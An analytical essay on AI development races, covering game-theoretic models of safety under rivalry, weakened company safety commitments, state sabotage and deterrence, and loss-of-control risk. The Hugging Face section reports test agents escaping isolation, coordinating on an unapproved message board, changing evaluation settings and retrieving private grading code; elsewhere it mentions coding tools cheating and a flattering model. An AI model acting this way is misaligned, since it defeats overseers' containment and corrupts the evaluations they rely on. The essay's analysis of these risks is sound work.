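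Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.5, which gives the follower nearly a 50% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × (1 − e) to the follower, where e is the enmity between the teams. If enmity is 1, that is worth nothing, so the follower cuts its precautions and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. The leader is secure only when its safety level has fallen to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. The follower could then win only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain.

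If enmity is 0.5, the leader can stop at a safety level of 0.6. The follower then gets 0.3 whether it overtakes or not. In general, for a lead of Δ, the follower stops trying to overtake when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. So a leader with a large lead can afford to be careful, as Aschenbrenner argues.

The calculation changes if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and its payoff from winning is es higher than from losing. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(2e), or μ/(en) with n teams. If each team knows only its own capability x, two teams settle on s = x/(1 + e), so weaker teams take more risks.

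The table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas give when μ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk because teams will accept more danger to stop a rival they fear. Adding teams usually raises it too. If teams don't know who is ahead, each has a smaller chance of winning in a race of five than in a race of two, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous. If they do know, the leader of a larger field is more likely to have a rival close behind, which gives it more reason to cut back on safety.

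Knowing how far along its rivals are raises the risk, because a team that sees a rival just ahead can tell that skimping on safety would put it in the lead, while a team that doesn't know where it stands can't be sure.

The risk is sometimes lower when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, it is 42% if they do and 56% if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also lower the risk slightly if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams take risks in that case and they are less likely to win against more rivals.

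These percentages illustrate how a race can defeat the aims of everyone in it, though they aren't forecasts. With two teams and an enmity of 1, if everyone's capability will be public, each team starts with about a 29% chance of getting what it wants, compared with 50% if both took every precaution. Yet neither can do better by changing its own choice alone. Once the teams know who is ahead, a follower with an enmity of 1 gains nothing from an agreement to take every precaution, because it loses either way. Bitter rivals therefore have more reason to agree on safety before they know who is ahead.

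*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hurts every team equally. If a careless developer suffered most of the damage itself, it would take more care. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a winner-takes-all race in which the size of the disaster makes no difference. Every racer faces the same danger, so it cancels out when each decides whether to wait, and they all deploy as if the danger did not exist.

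### When knowing more makes a race safer

In the original model the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore added a measure of how decisive a small lead is. In their version, a state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

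where m is the decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. If the gap is wide, the follower gives up and the leader can take its time, but if it is narrow, both cut corners. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gives a state little advantage even in a close race, so knowledge makes the race safer overall. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than secrecy only if m was above about 6.

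They illustrate this with Cold War cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried a satellite into orbit four months later. In the "missile gap" case, the Soviets hid their weakness. By 1961 they had four long-range missiles to the Americans' 40, yet the Americans built more than 1,000 by 1965. These cases fit the theory only loosely, because building more missiles doesn't necessarily mean building them less safely, and the satellite race endangered few people.

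Their account of early work on the atomic bomb is more useful. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew how much a given effort would help, and scientists in rival countries kept publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending rose steeply. A race can therefore become more decisive, and more dangerous, as the goal gets closer.

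Whether openness would make the race to AGI safer, as Kreps argues, depends partly on how much AI companies think a small lead matters. They publish test scores, and the leading companies' scores are close together. Publishing them does limited harm while the companies keep overtaking each other, because no small lead is decisive. If they came to believe that a lead of a few weeks would let one of them start an intelligence explosion that nobody else could match, the same scores would give each of them a reason to hurry.

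### Do people race like this?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people race each other in a game. In each round, a player moved one step by choosing "Safe" or one and a half steps by choosing "Unsafe", which also paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's chance of a setback, which could happen only if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

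The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. In exploratory analyses of the data from 338 players, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 80 to 90% higher if the opponent had just done so. Players also tended to take fewer risks when they were ahead, though this was not statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses.

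The experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on these patterns, because the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. If the patterns hold up, they are partly good news, because players also became safer after the opponent made a safe move, so caution can spread as well as haste. But an AI company has less reason to be careful than the players did, because its accidents can hurt other people, whereas setbacks in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risks.

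### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading companies have written their likely response to careless rivals into their safety frameworks, the public documents that set out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development.

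In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy saying that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

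Two companies that followed these conditions faithfully could not lower each other's safety standards, because neither would be the first to release a dangerous system without safeguards. A third company with no such policy could lower the standards of both. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether its safeguards were still the more protective ones. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were reaching the framework's most serious thresholds.

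On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company made this commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to drop it to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

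The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promises to follow them if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. Its reasoning, which is close to that of Armstrong and colleagues, is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

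Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. The company's explanation also deserves some suspicion, because blaming rivals is a convenient way out of a burdensome promise. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy, however, that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". If competition was the reason, merely expecting careless rivals was enough to make Anthropic weaken its promise, as the model predicts for teams that choose their safety levels in advance.

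A weaker promise does not prove that a company is taking less care. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model in November 2026 by at least six weeks, without waiting for anyone else. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, gives more direct evidence of reduced care in his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. He writes that in 2023 companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model.

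Brundage accepts that some of the change came from testers getting better. But he argues that better testing would also have caught more faults before release, which didn't happen. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and coding tools from several companies cheated on the problems people gave them. These failures support his view that competition shortened the tests, although newer models also do more things that can go wrong.

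### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, although they were supposed to be isolated. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

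On 7 August, OpenAI paused work involving its next model, Astra, that did not meet new security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Astra had played no part in the break-in. By 18 August, the company had paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had also built a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

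Ordinary error explains much of this. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI had underestimated how quickly its models were improving at such tasks and realised its safety assumptions were too weak. A developer with no rivals could have made the same mistake. Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company, found that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. Rendall and colleagues cite a July incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The institute is a government body with no model to sell, so if its containment also failed, competition cannot be the whole explanation.

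Competition may still have made the error more likely. Isolating dangerous software and monitoring it are old practices in computer security, and OpenAI tightened both within weeks once it decided to. It could probably have done so before the test if it had been willing to wait. A developer under less pressure would have found it easier to build the barriers first, but this is an inference from how quickly OpenAI acted afterwards. A record that someone proposed better isolation before July, and that a manager refused because it would take too long, would be much stronger evidence. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could uncover such a record, if one exists.

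The break-in also shows a gap in the original model, which assumes that only the winner's finished AI can cause a disaster. These agents did their damage during a test, in the middle of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied a version in which the loser's safety level matters too, and found that the race becomes more dangerous. Each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and remains exposed to the other's carelessness, so both take fewer precautions.

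OpenAI's response fits the simple picture of a race less well, because it suggests that a visible failure can slow a developer down, at least briefly. OpenAI delayed its own work while its rivals carried on. Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, said that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first pause.

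### How racing might help safety

Defenders of fast development argue that researchers need the most advanced models to study the dangers of advanced models. Findings about a weak model may not hold for a stronger one, and a strong model can do safety research itself. If safety work advances only as fast as AI does, slowing AI down gains little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this argument fairly in *Against racing to AGI*, although they oppose racing.

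The break-in supports part of this. OpenAI learned something about agents working together that it could hardly have learned from the chatbots of 2023. But it could have learned the same thing if it had built such agents later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. AI researchers could make up for the lost time, but only if companies assign them to safety, and competition gives companies a reason to assign them to capabilities instead.

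They also argue that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. A test that finds a dangerous ability prevents no harm if the company feels it must go ahead anyway. OpenAI could act on what it learned in July because it was willing to pause. Safety research might also make restraint more attractive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game in which two companies choose how fast to develop AI, and finds that faster safety progress favours slowing down over racing.

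Another reply is that customers and courts punish companies for unsafe products. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this by giving careless developers some chance of being found out and losing all their sales. In the model, competitors share the market in proportion to their speed, so a careless company that works one and a half times as fast as its careful rival gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. If precautions cost nothing, carelessness earns less on average than care when the chance of exposure is above one in six. Precautions do cost something, so the chance would need to be higher.

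There is some evidence for this kind of discipline. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, and in May it published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety practices fit Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). GovAI notes that companies' voluntary frameworks also became a basis for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. A company that weakens its framework may therefore weaken the standard that regulators later hold it to.

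Customers are good at punishing faults they notice, but they are less likely to notice a danger that arises while a company trains or tests a model in private. Hugging Face, for example, was attacked by a model during a test, not let down by a product it had bought. Courts can make a company pay for that kind of damage, which gives it a reason to take more care next time. But neither customers nor courts could do much after a disaster that left nobody in control of the system, so the threat of a penalty is least credible for the most serious accidents.

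Companies also say they need to compete because revenue pays for safety research. Anthropic warns that if responsible developers paused alone, they would lose the ability to do that research. This is plausible, because studying the largest models takes expensive chips and access that few universities have. But a company that has the money may not spend it on safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI never kept the promise. Several safety researchers resigned that year, complaining that commercial deadlines came before safety.

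In August 2026 OpenAI said it was putting more computing power into understanding how its systems reason and act. It announced its new safety measures a month after the break-in, but denied that they were simply a reaction to it.

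## How rival states could stop, steal or fight over a lead

A developer that takes every precaution can still lose its lead if another government steals its work or attacks it. The security dilemma could lead a government to do so even if neither side wants a war. A state that builds superintelligence to defend itself cannot prove that it will never use it to attack, so its rivals have to plan for that possibility.

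The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mildest when defending is easier than attacking and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A border minefield, for example, threatens nobody who stays on the other side. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are harder to tell apart. A system that finds weaknesses in a country's own computer networks can also find them in a rival's, and the data center running it looks the same from outside in either case.

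Rendall and colleagues add that tests of what AI can do are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was the stronger side. If one had secretly broken into the other's military networks, the victim might enter a crisis without knowing how weak it was.

States that feared a rival's rise have sometimes considered striking first. In the early 1960s the US government seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

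### Theft or attack

Katzke and Futerman start from two beliefs that they think the case for racing requires. The first is that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. To do that, it would have to overcome nuclear deterrents and arrive as a sudden leap, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to survive, because a state that didn't understand it would have no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman then ask what such a state would do if it saw that the United States was about to succeed.

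A rival could steal a model's weights, which are files. Copying them would close much of the gap at little cost. A theft that cut a two-year lead to two months would leave the leader little military advantage unless AI was improving extremely fast. However, Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China has fewer advanced chips, so it might be unable to compete even with the same models.

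The United States could make theft harder by moving the project to a guarded site, cutting it off from the internet and watching the staff. That might put off some of the best researchers, and it would concentrate the work in a few places that a rival could attack. If the security worked, the rival would be unable to catch up and would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent soon, so it would have to act before the Americans finished. Katzke and Futerman think it might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centers and chip factories. It would hope the fighting stayed limited, since neither side would want an all-out nuclear war.

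Better security therefore reduces the risk of theft but raises the risk of an attack. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which relies on locking down American laboratories to secure a long lead. If the plan worked, China would lose theft as its best alternative to an attack.

China might not attack, because the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and think a state might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

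### Three ways out

Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not know what superintelligence could do, the state hid its progress from them, or they thought they could win.

They dismiss the first condition on the grounds that a country whose rivals are unaware has no reason to race against them, but a government might expect its rival to become aware in three years and want to finish by then. Awareness also comes in degrees. Chinese leaders could take AI seriously enough to spend heavily on it without believing that it could ever find their submarines. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. But it is risky to rely on this, because Americans have published the plan. Anyone in Beijing can read Amodei's essay, which calls for "robust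 military superiority".

A project of this size is hard to hide because it needs enormous amounts of electricity, construction and chips, and employs researchers whose movements a rival can follow. It is easier to hide how close the project is to success, which is what a rival most needs to know, because a better training method does not show up in satellite photographs. But a rival that could see the project and not judge its progress might assume the worst.

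The third condition may come closest to describing the world today, since a country that is only slightly behind has more to gain from catching up than from starting a war. Katzke and Futerman object that such a close race would leave no time for safety work, when having that time was supposed to be the main benefit of a lead. The condition also has to hold for every nuclear-armed rival. Russia has little hope of building superintelligence first, so a race close enough to reassure China would not reassure Russia, and Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack.

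A believable promise would be a fourth way out. Parfit's stranded driver shows why a winner's promise is hard to believe, but Delaney describes one way to strengthen it. The United States could instruct its AI not to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. China would still need a way to check that the rule was there and worked.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

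In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that rivals would attack such a project and propose using that threat to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang had placed the "AI War" advertisement two months earlier. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that any state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project, and so should not try.

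They describe a ladder of attacks, from the least to the most severe.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, corrupting training, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data center or its power supply, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centers or power plants |
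| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centers, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

The clearest trigger would be what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of a first-rate AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. Rivals would have reason to stop it whether they expected the leader to keep or lose control of the result.

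Hendrycks and colleagues think a leader could not protect itself from sabotage or spying. Building data centers deep underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction. Keeping out a superpower's spies would be no easier. At most American AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and removing them would send much of the industry's talent abroad.

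If they are right, a government thinking of racing to build superintelligence would expect to lose its investment before the project paid off. States could still use AI in their economies and armies, and they could use the threat of sabotage to press for inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to put large data centers far from cities and to agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

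The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas this strategy requires a state to strike before its rival has harmed anyone. Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when the superpowers were fairly safe from each other because neither could gain by striking first.

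### Knowing when to attack

A threat of sabotage can deter only if both sides know what would trigger it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that a red line must be impossible to avoid on the way to the forbidden goal, and that rivals must be able to see when someone crosses it. A red line at fully automated research would come so late that rivals might have almost no time to respond. A company could also approach it in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Anthropic already uses its models to help build their successors while people choose the direction, and no obvious moment separates that from fully automated research.

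Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections, but a state cannot make a precise threat until it learns from inspections what its rival is doing. It could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, which would look more like blackmail.

Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify starting a war. He also thinks that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Each would watch the other with something close to paranoia, and he and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that if the first to finish wins everything, each side will release an unsafe system to stop the other from getting there first.

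Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence under most projections, leaving time to act. They also think vague red lines can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

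That example is less reassuring than it looks. Rivals have no everyday reason to attack the American power grid, so they can stay well away from the line. AI companies keep moving closer to automated research because it makes them money, so a vague line there is much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they say that the dangers their critics describe come from the race rather than from their strategy. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to a mistaken attack whether or not anyone has adopted the strategy. If Mazarr is right that no one can tell when to attack, the strategy is less likely to keep the peace, but that doesn't make racing any safer.

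Covert sabotage would add to the confusion, because training runs often go wrong without any interference. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as useful cover for an attacker, but it could also lead a laboratory to blame a rival for its own bug. A government could make a similar mistake about a break-in. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without OpenAI's approval, but a government that suffered a similar break-in might reasonably suspect a deliberate attack.

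### Is a delay enough?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers whose training run has gone wrong can return to the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq then pursued a secret weapons programme whose scale inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other, and both continue, but more slowly.

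This is a good objection to sabotage as a way of preventing superintelligence, but it should not reassure a country that is racing. That country wants to finish well ahead of its rivals, and an attack that delays it by six months can erase a six-month lead. Two critics to whom Hendrycks and Khoja respond put the United States and China only months apart. If each side delayed the other equally, the leader would keep its lead, but the race would be slower and more dangerous for both.

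Delaney roughly estimates a 25% chance that conflict between the United States and China over superintelligence will slow AI by six months or more. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American development by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these three probabilities gives about 25%.

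By his own definitions, however, the first two steps already include the six-month delay, and together they have a 42% chance of happening. The 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way. In the remaining 17% of cases, China attacks successfully but the United States fights back or carries on. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are right, racing is a poor way to keep a lead of a few months.

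Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up with the other and makes its own systems harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience over an all-out race. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather leave projects vulnerable to attack, because they think a fortified project would frighten rivals. Which advice is better depends on what rivals expect. A project they cannot reach would alarm them if they think a lead would be decisive, but if they expect slow and uneven progress, as Mazarr does, protecting data centers mainly makes them less tempting to attack.

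### Forty-three war games

People have acted out this choice in games, though no state has yet faced it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop "radically transformative AI". The paper draws on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent expert led the three senior facilitators through a structured review of what they had seen.

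Theft of model weights or algorithms was one of the most common events. Companies usually supported their own governments. They stressed safety to officials but often neglected it in private. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. When one side was clearly ahead, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. Good outcomes nearly always required rivals to coordinate, but deception was common even after they signed agreements.

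These results fit the choice between theft and attack, and Katzke and Futerman cite the games in support of it. But the games are weak evidence about what governments would do. The designers built the game to resemble a race and to teach players about catastrophic risks, so it cannot show whether states would race. A player who orders a missile strike also loses nothing if it goes wrong, and a game that lasts less than five hours on average leaves little time for the caution of real bureaucracies. The games do show that people who accept the racers' assumptions often find an attack reasonable.

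Running the games also made the facilitators much more worried about a direct military conflict and more willing to accept China "winning", especially under an agreement that guaranteed the independence of Western states.

### If nuclear weapons still deter

A rival has much less reason to attack if its nuclear weapons will keep protecting it. James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its weapons make it very hard to invade. On this view, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

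To prevent nuclear retaliation, superintelligence would have to destroy almost every enemy weapon at once or stop almost every warhead. A defender could use decoys and smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country along drug-trafficking routes. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested that China could keep missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, where no hostile navy could follow them. A general could also choose between plans by privately tossing a coin, and even a superintelligence could not predict the result.

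Fearon accepts that some of these measures would be dangerous in themselves. They would also take time, which a sudden leap might not allow. Rendall and colleagues are also wary of anyone who claims to know the limits of superintelligence. They compare people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

Fearon concludes that fear of a rival building superintelligence first justifies neither an intensive arms race nor a preemptive attack. His argument weakens both Aschenbrenner's case for racing and Katzke and Futerman's case that racing would lead to war. But even if he is right, an American race could provoke an attack if China's leaders wrongly believe it would produce a military advantage. If he is wrong and they know it, they have the strongest reason to attack. Racing for military dominance looks attractive only if he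 is wrong and rivals find out too late.

Fearon's argument is weaker against other reasons to race. A country might still want a lead for prosperity or for an advantage in a limited war. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

### Is China racing?

Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the Chinese government does not talk or act in public as though it were racing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that claims of a Chinese race to superintelligence come almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. They also doubt that the US government has raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its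 powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

A state's public behaviour cannot rule out a secret programme, as the Soviet biological weapons effort showed. But a secret AI project big enough to take the lead would need a great many advanced chips, and China is short of them.

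If China is not racing, the United States would give up less by slowing down. The claim that someone else will build superintelligence soon anyway would then apply mainly to American companies, which the US government can regulate. This would seriously weaken the national security case for racing.

But an advocate of racing could reply that the best time to race is while the other side is not trying. China would have little reason to attack a project that its leaders did not fear. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence, so American success might take them by surprise.

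This strategy would work only if China stayed unconcerned until the end, and President Trump's public talk of winning makes that less likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the idea of a race takes hold. If its leaders realised the danger only when the United States was close to winning, they would have no time to catch up and little time to negotiate, so sabotage would be more tempting.

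Rival states could try to slow American AI development without attacking American soil, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. When players in the game Intelligence Rising used force before the final stage, it was mostly over Taiwan. In the game, losing the chips slowed AI development but did not stop it.

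## Whether the winner would get what it raced for

A state that builds superintelligence first, despite its rivals' spies and saboteurs, still has to control the system and keep the people who command it within the law. The system may also give the state less power over other countries than it had hoped.

### Fast progress and control

Katzke and Futerman argue that people are more likely to lose control of a superintelligence in exactly the circumstances that would make racing worthwhile. They take no position on how high that risk is.

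To give its owner a decisive military advantage, the first superintelligence would have to overcome the armies of any rival or coalition of rivals, as well as the best AI they had by then. If AI improves gradually, rivals a few months behind will have systems that are nearly as good. A decisive advantage therefore requires AI to improve very rapidly around the level of superintelligence, perhaps because AI is doing the research. But rapid improvement leaves developers little time to learn how to control each new system, and a method that works on one may fail on a far more capable successor. Losing control would also be most dangerous in this case, because a system able to defeat every other army could defeat its owner's too.

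The doubtful part of the argument is the claim that a gradual lead could not become decisive. Katzke and Futerman defend it mainly in a footnote. They expect rivals to see that they are losing and to attack or steal the technology in time. They also expect the benefits of gradual progress to spread across borders, as happened with earlier general-purpose technologies. But if the leader pulls away in small steps, rivals could see that they are losing and still not attack, because no single step seems worth a war.

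Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) looks for a way to pull away without fighting anyone. When economies all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could turn its output into more workers, and its growth rate would rise with the size of its economy. Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates this with the formula

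Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and grows by 3% a year, while the rest of the world has 40% and grows by 2%. After 30 years the larger economy would be six times the size of the smaller one, and after 33 years about 50 times. The formula breaks down soon afterwards, when it predicts infinite output. Even this route ends in very fast change, but the leader would have had decades to learn how to control AI.

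The leader would need to produce more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise that share above half, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

The leader would also have to stop everyone else from copying it, which Forethought considers the most serious obstacle. American companies would compete to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories are, and buyers could take apart any robot or chip they obtained. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that spying and copying happen at human speed, so a country with a head start of months or years in an intelligence explosion could stay ahead of them. That may be true, but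 the argument then depends on a fast lead instead of a gradual one, which brings back the problem of control.

According to the "dominance doctrine" described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), even a small lead would keep growing once AI did all the research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that no lasting gap in capability had opened up between the United States and China, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and far more private AI investment ($109 billion in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion). But people were still doing most of the research then, so this is weak evidence about what would happen once AI did it all.

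Katzke and Futerman have therefore found a strong tendency rather than a rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fast and gradual progress are equally likely. Fast progress gives the leader a 60% chance of a decisive lead and a 40% risk of losing control, while gradual progress gives it a 20% chance and a 10% risk. Three quarters of decisive leads then come with fast progress, so the risk of losing control is 32.5% when the leader has a decisive lead, compared with 25% overall. A government that races for a decisive lead should plan for the higher figure.

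### Does it matter who builds it?

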